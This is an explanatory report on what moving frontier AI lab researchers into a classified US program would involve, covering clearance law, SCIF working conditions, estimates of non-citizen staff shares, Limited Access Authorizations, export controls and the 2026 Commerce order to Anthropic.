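# Could frontier AI researchers be moved into a classified US program?

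## What would a classified AI project require of its researchers?

Frontier labs, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general AI models. They hire from many countries and protect their methods as trade secrets, as other technology companies do. Since 2024 a number of people have argued that this protection is too weak, and that the US government should, or eventually will, bring the work into its classification system. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted this move in "IV. The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI in its *2024 Report to Congress*. In April 2025 the founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI published *America's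 Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), the result of about a year's work on how such a program might run.

A classified AI project is any arrangement in which frontier AI research is itself a government secret. It could be one guarded team inside a company or a national program that absorbs the labs entirely. Either way, it needs people who are legally allowed to see the secrets and willing to accept the working conditions.

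### What classification is

Information is classified when an authorized official formally declares it secret because its release would harm national security. Most of the rules are in Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009. The three levels differ by the harm the official expects from a leak: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

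A security clearance is a government finding that a person is eligible for information at a given classification level. To see a particular secret, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that their own work requires it. Two categories of information carry further restrictions. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) mostly covers intelligence and how agencies collect it. Special Access Programs (SAPs) cover projects, such as some new weapons, whose sponsors want to limit access to fewer people than a Top Secret clearance would allow. Each compartment or program requires its own approval, so two people with identical clearances may know nothing of each other's work.

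Under the order, an official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. A training method that a company invents with its own money does not obviously qualify, however dangerous its release might be. Congress wrote a broader rule for nuclear weapons design, which is secret no matter who works it out, but an equivalent for AI would require another statute. The government therefore usually brings a company's research under the order through a contract, which makes it research produced for the government. The subject matter is much less of an obstacle. The order's list of classifiable topics includes cryptology and scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and its ban on classifying basic research covers only research with no clear link to national security.

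Presidents can change much of this on their own. Congress has legislated on parts of the system, but presidents have more often set the rules by executive order, including those on who gets access, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

### The working day

A frontier lab researcher who trained models at the Top Secret/SCI level would work in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF (pronounced "skiff"), a space built to keep secrets from leaking. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes typical SCIFs as having thick concrete walls, armed guards, computers with no connection to outside networks, and zones where nobody may bring a phone, a USB stick or even a fitness tracker. Notes stay in the building too. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, an Alignment Forum post,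 recommends SCIFs for outside auditors of AI models, who could work as they please inside but could not leave with paper or flash drives. The post lists inconvenience and upkeep as the two main drawbacks.

Working on an isolated network would probably bother AI researchers more than working without a phone. Harris and Harris point out that frontier researchers rely heavily on open-source software to move fast, and that attackers could use that software, or the researchers' AI coding assistants, as a way in. On an isolated network, someone has to inspect every outside package before it enters, and any assistant has to run on machines inside the network. The chapter *Lock Down the Labs* in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* goes further, calling for strict limits on outside software and more than one person's sign-off before any code runs. The sign-off rule alone would change the job for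 researchers who learn by running many small experiments.

Compartments also restrict what researchers can discuss with each other. A researcher improving a model's training data might not be allowed to know how colleagues changed the training algorithm. The labs were far more open when Aschenbrenner was writing. He estimated that thousands of people across them had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and said that people discussed the secrets at parties.

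People who sign the government's nondisclosure agreement accept prepublication review, in which officials read a paper, talk or book before it is released. This obligation continues after they leave the job. Information stays classified for ten years by default if an official can't settle on an earlier date, and it can stay classified for 25. The labs had already stopped publishing their main advances by 2024, so a frontier researcher would lose less than an academic would. But the penalty for disclosure would be harsher, because breaking a company's confidentiality rules can lead to dismissal or a lawsuit, while leaking classified information can lead to prison.

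Some requirements would apply outside working hours. Harris and Harris say that real personnel security for a project of this kind includes detailed questions about where applicants' relatives live and where applicants have travelled, continuous monitoring of staff and their communications, and handing over personal phones and laptops for review. They concede that these measures "slow down research and frustrate researchers". Aschenbrenner also mentions "reduced freedom to leave" but does not explain what he means by it.

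No one knows how much these requirements would slow research. Aschenbrenner argues that a lab working at 90 percent speed with its secrets intact is better than one whose secrets China has stolen, but his figure is illustrative and not based on a measurement. Harris and Harris worry enough about the slowdown to want public funding for tools that would make high-security research less painful.

### Three degrees of project

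*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats government control as a spectrum and studies the strongest end. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks.) Three points on that spectrum are enough to consider what a project would require of its staff.

| Arrangement | What becomes secret | Who would have to be cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
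| Cleared team inside a company | One line of work, such as code-breaking or a single training method | The team, its managers, and the engineers and security staff who can reach its files |
| Cleared contractor program | A company's most advanced models and the methods behind them, under a government contract | Most researchers and infrastructure staff on those models, plus some senior executives |
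| Single national project | All frontier research, merged and moved to secure sites | Nearly everyone on the sites, from lead scientists to data center technicians |

The contractor program resembles how Boeing or Lockheed Martin builds military aircraft. The company stays private and may sell other products to the public, but to hold classified contracts it needs a government approval called a facility clearance, which requires some of its executives to be vetted too.

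Advocates of secrecy tend to say that few people need access to the secrets. Aschenbrenner thinks only "dozens" of people at a given lab truly need the key implementation details of a given algorithmic breakthrough. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft, made a related point to AI Frontiers about a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. He said most work at a lab does not require direct access to the full weights, so the report's strictest security level, which is meant to stop the best-resourced state spies, would apply only to small groups working directly on the frontier models.

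These estimates are more plausible for weights than for ideas. A weights file is enormous and stored on a server, so a lab can restrict it to a few people and let everyone else query the model. An algorithmic insight is something people know, and researchers told Harris and Harris that one expert can pass it to another in ten minutes. To protect insights too, the government has to clear everyone who knows them or reorganize the lab so that fewer people do. "Dozens" is also a figure per breakthrough, and a frontier model combines many. The people who put them together need to know most of them.

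Aschenbrenner's plan for a single national project would move a core research team of "a few hundred" to a secure location. That number doesn't include people working at the data centers where models are trained and later run. Under his plan, those sites would also need cleared staff and military-grade protection.

### What the proposals have to say about staff

Aschenbrenner's account is the most vivid of the three and the most relaxed about recruitment. He expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, with the labs merging more or less "voluntarily", perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. He insists that his main claim is a forecast, though he plainly also thinks the project is necessary. He mentions the vetting and the monitoring, but treats the researchers' consent as nearly given. He says that joining will be their duty, that the secure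 site "won't be so bad", and that the small circle now in San Francisco will move to the desert together. He gives no estimate in the chapter of how many of the few hundred researchers would pass the vetting or how many would refuse. He also wants Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO allies in the coalition, which makes the citizenship of the staff an unresolved problem for his own plan.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission listed its AGI program first among its recommendations, and all 12 members voted for the report. It asked Congress for multiyear authority to sign contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and for a "DX rating", the Pentagon's top priority mark, which obliges suppliers to fill an order ahead of others. The recommendation does not mention researchers or clearances, or specify that the work would be secret. Tong noted in the Reuters article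 *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but offered no specific investment strategy. The recommendation's emphasis on contracts suggests something like the contractor program, despite the Manhattan Project label.

Only Gladstone AI treats personnel as a separate problem. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and former intelligence officers. In their chapter on personnel security, they write that Chinese intelligence pressures researchers through relatives and property in China, and that the targets can include US citizens of Chinese origin. They also write that many of the world's best AI researchers come from abroad, including from China, and that American AI depends on them. They call this a direct trade-off between security and the depth of technical talent.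 Much of their evidence is anonymous and parts of the text are redacted, so outsiders can't check how common the pressure is. But the trade-off exists either way, because strict vetting shrinks the pool of researchers.

They propose two main remedies. The first is to expand Limited Access Authorizations, restricted permissions that let a non-citizen see some classified information without a clearance. The second is faster vetting by private firms, because the people they interviewed consider the government's own process too slow for the purpose and say it misses a lot of useful data, including much that is publicly available. A president would then sign an order certifying the firms' results and allowing labs to hire and fire based on them. The order is essential because private screening is not a government finding of eligibility. On its own, screening could protect a company's trade secrets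 but could not admit anyone to classified work.

Harris and Harris also doubt that the government could run such a project day to day. Most of the specialists they asked thought it too slow. Harris and Harris would limit its role to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. Under this arrangement, the researchers would stay on company payrolls.

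### The position in December 2026

None of the three proposals had become policy by December 2026. On October 4, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to consider the government's role in AI (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its members include the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force does no AI research. It adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027, and its first meeting discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). One of its vice chairs is building a system for labs to report breaches and other incidents.

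The nearest thing to a classified AI project is a narrower measure under consideration at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency. Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA is considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The story, which ran on Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two anonymous sources, who also described limits on customers' use of AI to find weaknesses in encryption and a requirement that the NSA get a first look at significant code-breaking results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that the labs had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption.

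A classified project would consist of one or more cleared teams inside companies, working on one subject. This would be unusual because, although the government often requires clearances for private employees on sensitive government contracts, Reuters noted that it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research themselves.

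Most of what would determine how the NSA's proposals affect staff is still open. The NSA has shared the proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not find out whether they would become formal requirements, who would impose or police them, how the government would enforce a clearance rule, or how widely it would apply. The legal basis is also unclear, because classification under an executive order covers only information that the government owns, controls or had produced for it, and the labs did this work for themselves. It is also unclear what would happen to foreign staff. The companies would have to seek exemptions for them or limit the research to Americans. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers could have their own results classified and then lose the right to read them.

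## How many frontier AI researchers are not US citizens?

A rule that limited code-breaking research to Americans would exclude some of each lab's researchers, but nobody outside the labs knows what share, because no frontier lab publishes the citizenship of its staff. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that its policy positions could provoke visa actions against its employees. *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company did not say how many employees this could affect.

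Most commonly cited figures measure where researchers were born or studied. Readers often mistake them for citizenship figures, which can make the problem for a classified AI project look about twice as large as it is.

### Four meanings of "foreign"

A hypothetical researcher grew up in Shanghai, took her first degree there and a doctorate in Pittsburgh, and then joined a San Francisco lab on a work visa. She will always be foreign-born and foreign-educated. Export law classes her as a "foreign person" until she gets permanent residence (a green card), and then treats her much like a citizen. She becomes eligible for a security clearance only when she naturalises, normally after five more years, and investigators will then ask about her relatives in Shanghai.

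Of these measures, only citizenship determines eligibility for a clearance, although the Limited Access Authorizations that Harris and Harris want to expand are a partial way around that requirement. A lab with a mostly foreign-born staff could therefore still put nearly all of them forward for clearances, if they had arrived long enough ago to become citizens. Foreign-born and foreign-educated researchers are also not the same group, since some people born abroad were educated in the US and some Americans studied abroad.

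On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, as Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the main statute on exports of technology with both civilian and military uses as the most likely legal basis. Export rules normally don't restrict green-card holders' access, but "foreign national" would ordinarily include them. The government had not published the order when Just Security wrote, so it was unclear which of Anthropic's employees it covered. Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration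 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

### Where top researchers come from

The most quoted numbers on AI talent come from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute, a Chicago think tank, first published in 2020. Its analysts looked up where 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine learning conference that accepts roughly a fifth of submissions, had studied and worked. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) returned to this dataset, which Sheehan had helped to build, in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* Of the 675 researchers, 59 percent, or about 400, worked at US institutions. Within that group, 31 percent had taken their first degree in the United States, 27 percent in China, 11 percent in Europe, 11 percent in India and the remaining fifth elsewhere.

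Among top authors at US institutions, 69 percent earned their first degree abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang call the first degree "a rough proxy for country of origin", and it probably undercounts the foreign-born, since it classes people who immigrated as children or came for college as American. It also doesn't indicate legal status. The sample includes professors and graduate students as well as company researchers.

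The update, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) from MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's former in-house think tank, uses authors from NeurIPS 2022. The conference's accepted papers had grown from 1,428 to 2,671, and the US share of the sampled authors had fallen from 59 to 42 percent. Of those at US institutions, 75 percent now had American or Chinese first degrees, up from 58 percent. A Singapore newspaper summary, Mai (2025) in *Think Tank*, puts the Chinese share at nearly 40 percent and above the American share. If both sources are right, the Chinese share was between 37.5 and 40 percent and the American share between 35 and 37.5 percent. The share with a foreign first degree would then have fallen slightly, to between 62.5 and 65 percent.

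The mix of foreign researchers changed much more than their total share. Researchers from countries other than the United States and China fell from 42 percent of the US group to 25 percent. Chinese-educated researchers would be harder to clear for a classified project than British or Canadian ones, so clearing the foreign researchers can become harder even when their total share barely changes.

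The White House's Council of Economic Advisers used the same conference data to estimate how many researchers enter and leave the country. In its *AI Talent Report* (2025), it called the sample far from a perfect proxy for science and engineering doctorates in general, though perhaps a closer match for AI. The sample has probably become less representative of frontier labs since 2022, because the labs have stopped publishing much of their best work.

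Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got nearly the same number with a different method. Its *Voices of Innovation*, published in July 2023, listed the 100 US-affiliated authors with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index (a score that combines the two). The lists overlapped, leaving 217 people. Using CVs, LinkedIn profiles and biographies, CSET classed 152 of them, or 70 percent, as foreign-born or foreign-educated, including 50 from China, 14 from India, 10 from Britain and 9 from Taiwan. CSET describes 152 as a minimum because it did not count ambiguous cases as foreign, but a single graduate degree from abroad was enough for someone to be counted.

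CSET made no claim about anyone's immigration status, and its sample is a poor guide to the status of frontier lab staff. About three quarters of the 217 people in the sample worked mainly at universities while they published. Most were late in their careers or retired, and CSET thinks most of the immigrants among them probably arrived before 2010. Many of those immigrants will have become citizens long ago. A frontier lab probably has a much younger staff, so even if both groups had the same 70 percent foreign share, they could have very different numbers of people eligible for a clearance.

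### What outsiders know about particular labs

When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining it. Metz and Tan report in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that all 11 were immigrants educated in other countries and seven were born in China. But the 11 were star recruits, chosen one by one, and some may well have been US citizens by then. Metz and Tan also report that Meta won approval that year for about 6,300 H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, second only to Amazon. That figure covers the whole company, most of which does not train AI models.

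The comparable figure for Anthropic is smaller. US immigration data show 219 approved H-1B beneficiaries between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). This count leaves out non-citizens with green cards or other visas, such as the O-1 for "extraordinary ability", and recent graduates working on student visas. It may include people who have since left or changed status, and it doesn't separate researchers from other staff.

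Founder figures turn up often in this debate, perhaps because founders are easier to count than employees. The Institute for Progress' *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025) found that 25 of the 42 US companies on that year's Forbes list of 50 promising AI startups, or 60 percent, had at least one immigrant founder. Earlier counts gave 66 percent for the 2019 list and 65 percent for 2023. A company with five American founders and one immigrant counts the same as one founded entirely by immigrants, so these percentages don't measure the share of immigrants among founders or staff. Immigrant founders may also be US citizens. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder born in South Africa and one of the paper's examples, has been a US citizen since 2002.

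### Estimating the non-citizen share

Since nobody has counted citizenship inside the labs, the best available method is to start from the foreign-educated share and ask how many such people naturalise. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, surveys people who earned doctorates at US universities. In NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate*, the 2023 survey puts the number of people with computer science doctorates working in the United States at 31,050:

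- 10,850 citizens from birth
- 10,050 naturalised citizens
- 7,350 permanent residents
- 2,800 temporary residents

In the survey, about 65 percent were not US citizens from birth, which is close to the 69 percent of NeurIPS authors with foreign first degrees. Almost exactly half of those not born citizens (10,150 of 20,200) were still not citizens. Applying that half to the 69 percent gives a non-citizen share of about 35 percent. Sampling error in the survey could change the half by only two or three percentage points.

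Age matters far more, because the computer science figures include people who finished their doctorates in the 1980s and have had decades to naturalise. NCSES doesn't break computer science down by career stage in these tables, but its *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by selected demographic characteristics* gives that breakdown for all fields together. The table below applies those rates to the same 69 percent. The last column counts only temporary residents, who are roughly the "foreign persons" of export law.

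| If lab researchers resemble | Non-citizens among those not born citizens | Implied non-citizen share of all researchers | Implied foreign-person share of all researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer science doctorates of all ages | 50% | 35% | 10% |
| All fields, up to 5 years after the doctorate | 82% | 56% | 31% |
| All fields, 6–10 years after | 63% | 44% | 8% |
| All fields, 11–15 years after | 33% | 23% | 2% |

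Starting from the 2022 conference figures instead of 2019 lowers the non-citizen shares by at most five points.

Estimates of the share who are not US citizens range from a little under a quarter to a little over half. A lab whose US researchers are mostly within ten years of a doctorate would fall in the upper part of that range, and 35 to 50 percent is a reasonable guess. This guess depends on a judgment about the researchers' ages, which the labs don't publish either.

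New graduates give a rough check on the top of the range. Temporary visa holders earned 59.9 percent of US computer science doctorates in 2023, and citizens and permanent residents earned 34.5 percent; the status of the rest is unknown (NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*). The AAU, an association of research universities, cites a National Science Board finding that 73 percent of temporary visa holders who earned science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country about five years later. If computer scientists stay at that rate, and all citizens and permanent residents stay, about 56 percent of the graduates still in the country after five years would have held temporary visas when they earned their doctorates. Hardly any of them could have naturalised in that time, so a lab that hires mainly from new US doctorates would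 be hiring mostly non-citizens.

According to the Council of Economic Advisers, non-citizens have earned more than half of US doctorates in AI-relevant fields every year since 2003, including 59 percent in 2022, although the summary of the same report says "nearly half". For computer and information sciences as a whole, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, puts the share at 58 percent in 2024 (ITIF, 2025).

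### What could make the estimate wrong

The true share could be higher. People with a foreign first degree mostly arrived as adults, while the survey's naturalised citizens include some who came as children and so have had longer to naturalise. The naturalisation rate also depends heavily on country of origin. In NCSES's *Citizenship status of foreign-born STEM workers* (2026), which covers science and technology workers at all levels of education, about half of those from China had naturalised by 2023, compared with 40 percent of those from India and 87 percent of those from Vietnam.

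Much of that gap probably comes from the queue for green cards, because the wait for citizenship normally starts only when the green card arrives. CSET reported that Chinese professionals applying in a common category for people with advanced degrees waited about four years. Indians whose applications came up for review in November 2022 had waited at least 11 years, and one projection for those who joined the queue in 2018 was 54 years. An Indian researcher who joined a lab at 28 could be over 40 before becoming eligible for a clearance.

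Other factors lower the non-citizen share. The survey covers only people with doctorates, but labs also hire strong engineers without them. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that OpenAI has hired researchers straight from high school. Non-citizens earned only 11 percent of AI-relevant bachelor's degrees in the United States in 2022, so a team with many members who lack doctorates would have a larger share of citizens than the table implies. Labs may also prefer people with longer track records, who are more likely to have naturalised.

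These figures cover only people working in the United States. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and other frontier labs have research offices abroad, so the non-citizen share of a lab's worldwide research staff would be higher than the share in its US offices.

The foreign-person share is lower and in some ways more uncertain. Data on computer science doctorates suggest about 10 percent across all ages and about 30 percent among recent graduates. NCSES reports that 24 percent of all foreign-born science and engineering workers held temporary visas in 2023, 21 percent were permanent residents and 55 percent had naturalised. Applying the 24 percent to the NeurIPS figure gives about 17 percent.

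At a lab, the gap between the two shares consists almost entirely of permanent residents. On the all-ages figures, they would be about a quarter of the researchers. A lab could give them export-controlled work without a license but would have to keep them off classified work. It could count them without a new survey, because US employers already record on a federal form whether each new hire is a citizen, is a permanent resident or holds another kind of work permit.

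## Can non-citizens be given access to classified work?

Non-citizens, including permanent residents, can be given access to classified information only in rare cases and for one project at a time. Those who work for contractors cannot be given access to anything above Secret, so the current contractor rules would exclude all of them from a frontier project at the Top Secret/SCI level.

### The citizenship rule

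In 1994 Congress told the president to set procedures, by executive order or regulation, for access to classified information (statute on govinfo). Bill Clinton did so in August 1995 with *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995), which is still the basic text on who may hold a clearance.

Under the order, only US citizens are eligible. Investigators must have completed a background check, and the applicant's history must "affirmatively" show loyalty, honesty and discretion, as well as "freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". Because of the word "affirmatively", the burden is on the applicant, and a file with nothing bad in it may not be enough. An official who still has any doubt must resolve it in favor of national security by refusing access.

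The order has two exceptions. Section 3.3 lets people start work before their investigation ends, but the rules for contractors exclude non-citizens from this exception. Section 2.6 lets an agency give a non-citizen limited access if the agency has compelling mission reasons and the person has special expertise. The access covers only a specific program or contract and can't go beyond what the government would release to the person's own country. Investigators must also be able to examine the last ten years of the person's life.

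The ten-year condition is especially a problem for young researchers. A 30-year-old who left Beijing at 22 for an American doctorate spent two of those ten years in China, where American investigators would find it hard to check the researcher's background.

### Limited Access Authorizations

Companies that hold classified information follow a separate regulation, part 117 of title 32 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. It implements section 2.6 through the Limited Access Authorization (LAA), which has a stricter test. The person must have "unique or unusual skills" that a specific government contract urgently needs, and there must be no readily available citizen who has a clearance or could get one. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve. Companies must also make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that might require classified access.

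The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most US background investigations, handles applications for Limited Access Authorizations (LAAs). DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* limits access to the Secret level and ties each LAA to one program or project. The LAA ends when the project does, and any access outside its scope counts as a compromise of classified information. Before applying, the company needs an export license from the State Department or a disclosure official's written decision. It also needs an approved technology control plan, which is its written rules on which employees may access controlled technology. The researcher then goes through a Tier 5 investigation, the kind used for Top Secret clearances.

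An LAA does not cover:

- Top Secret information
- intelligence information
- communications security information, which concerns how the government protects its own messages
- nuclear weapons data
- anything that US officials have not cleared for release to the holder's country of citizenship
- secrets that other governments supplied

NATO secrets are also off limits, except to citizens of NATO countries working on a NATO contract.

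These exclusions would matter immediately for the cryptography rules the NSA is considering. Code-breaking research would probably count as intelligence or communications security information, so an LAA would not let a British cryptographer at Google or Anthropic continue it. Any exemption for foreign staff would need another legal basis.

A project classified at Secret would have more room to include non-citizens. A lab could plausibly argue that a particular Canadian researcher has skills no available American has. It would struggle to make the same argument for a third or more of its research staff, because the regulation reserves Limited Access Authorizations (LAAs) for "rare circumstances". Chinese citizens would have almost no chance at any level, because the United States would be very unlikely to approve releasing to China information it had classified to keep from China.

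Harris and Harris want to expand these permits, and the executive branch could probably do much of that without Congress, because the Secret ceiling and the list of exclusions are in a regulation. The order itself lets an agency head or their designated senior official make exceptions to section 2.6 to further "substantial national security interests". An exception for a British researcher would mostly require paperwork. An exception for a Chinese citizen would require an official to personally approve sharing information that the government is withholding from China, and few would want to. Expansion would therefore help most with the researchers who are already easiest to clear.

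### Citizens with relatives abroad

Naturalisation removes the citizenship bar, since the order treats naturalised citizens and citizens by birth alike. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, report that Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called in April for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign workers in the field. To help Indian researchers, who wait longest for green cards, a faster pathway would also have to shorten that wait.

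New citizens can still fail the next step, adjudication, in which an official weighs the findings of the background investigation. For contractor employees, the official applies national guidelines called SEAD 4, whose factors include foreign influence and foreign preference. These broadly match the phrases "potential for coercion" and "conflicting allegiances" in Clinton's order. The order does not disqualify dual citizens, so the adjudicator decides how much a second citizenship matters.

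Suppose the hypothetical researcher from Shanghai has become a US citizen and applies for a clearance. The order forbids discrimination by national origin, so officials can't refuse her because of where she was born. But they can consider that her parents still live in Shanghai, because someone there could threaten them to influence her, the kind of pressure Harris and Harris describe. She may be unable to remove this concern, even if she has done nothing wrong.

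In practice the two grounds are hard to separate, since most people with parents in Shanghai were born in China. The order doesn't set a limit on how many relatives are too many or how close they have to be. An official judges the whole file, and any remaining doubt counts against the researcher.

In January 2026 eleven US senators urged the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). They argued that China's security laws force its citizens to help its intelligence services, and that vetting therefore can't remove the risk. Their demand did not extend to naturalised Americans. But the parents of Chinese-born naturalised Americans are often still Chinese citizens, and an adjudicator who accepted the senators' reasoning could apply it to the parents.

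An applicant whom officials turn down gets a written explanation, as detailed as national security allows. She can hire a lawyer, ask for the investigative file, and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. An agency head can withhold any of these protections by certifying that providing it would reveal classified information and damage national security.

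### Export controls as an alternative

Labs can restrict access to sensitive technology without classifying anything. Under the Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have worked under this rule for decades. They comply through technology control plans.

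The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the rule, looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A good plan isolates the few tasks that need a license, so most employees can work normally.

AI labs would need to adapt the usual plan. An aircraft company can log who opens which file, but an internal AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. For instance, when a lab tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the person running the test may receive controlled information. Just Security therefore recommends that labs log what employees ask internal models and what the models return.

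Some roles would still require a license. Each application covers one foreign person, and officials review the person's résumé for the risk that the technology will go elsewhere. The employee can't do the controlled work while the application is pending. Nationals of partner countries can sometimes use an exception, but Chinese nationals have no comparable one. Separate rules cover military technology, and under those the government's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. Labs can't always predict which rules will cover a model's output. Just Security suggests keeping Chinese nationals away from tests designed to draw out weapons information while letting them use the models for other work.

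| Researcher | Security clearance | LAA, up to Secret | Export-controlled technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naturalised citizen | Can apply; foreign ties count | Not needed | No license |
| Green-card holder | Not eligible | Rare; depends on country of citizenship | No license |
| Temporary visa, partner country | Not eligible | Rare; depends on country of citizenship | License or exception |
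| Temporary visa, China | Not eligible | Very unlikely | License for each person; denial for military technology |

The main staffing advantage of export controls is that green-card holders can stay. The main weakness is that it is unclear how much of a frontier lab's know-how counts as controlled technology. A lab could follow its export-control plan perfectly even if the plan doesn't cover the training methods that Aschenbrenner worries about.

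### Vetting by level of access

Just Security argues that the depth of vetting should depend on how much damage a person's access could do. Most employees would need only immigration and government watch-list checks. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would face a review of their foreign contacts, including regular travel and continuing business or financial ties. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous checks and an assessment against the SEAD 4 factors. In its SL5 Standard for AI Security, the SL5 Task Force also recommends vetting people in grades, along with monitoring them and limiting what they can reach. SL5 is Security Level 5, the strictest level in the RAND report on model theft.

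Screening by immigration status alone would miss some cases. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, accusing him of hiding a recording device in the company's headquarters. He has pleaded not guilty. According to Dwoskin and colleagues, he is a Saudi national who had a green card and had lived in the United States for more than a decade. Export law would have treated him as an American. A review of contacts and finances would have applied to him, though it might not have found anything.

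The labs are hiring counterintelligence staff. Anthropic hired 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024 (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*).

State employment law makes vetting harder, particularly in California, where most frontier labs are headquartered. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer who uses an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". The law would also complicate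 Harris and Harris's second proposed remedy, in which private firms would do the vetting.

In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may" include "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum does not specify who would run the checks, which records agencies would share, or what a company should do with a bad result.

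According to Just Security, government vetting could ease the conflict with California's law. Agencies would keep the sensitive findings to themselves and send the lab only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Either change would have drawbacks for employees. A researcher who lost access because of a confidential recommendation might never learn why and, without further safeguards, would have less chance to contest the decision than someone denied a security clearance.

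### The June 2026 order

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 was an abrupt test of excluding foreign staff under export law. On June 9 Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused* summarizes a New York Times report that executives had less than 90 minutes to take the models down.

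Anthropic had described the order as covering every "foreign national", but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter used a narrower term from export law. It required a license for any export or deemed export of the two models "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the passage quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Green-card holders were therefore exempt. One of them was Andrej Karpathy, a prominent Anthropic researcher rumored to have been locked out, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*.

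Anthropic cut off all its customers from the models because it couldn't sort them by nationality, and it also stopped its foreign-person employees from using them. NDTV reports that management's explanations to staff changed several times.

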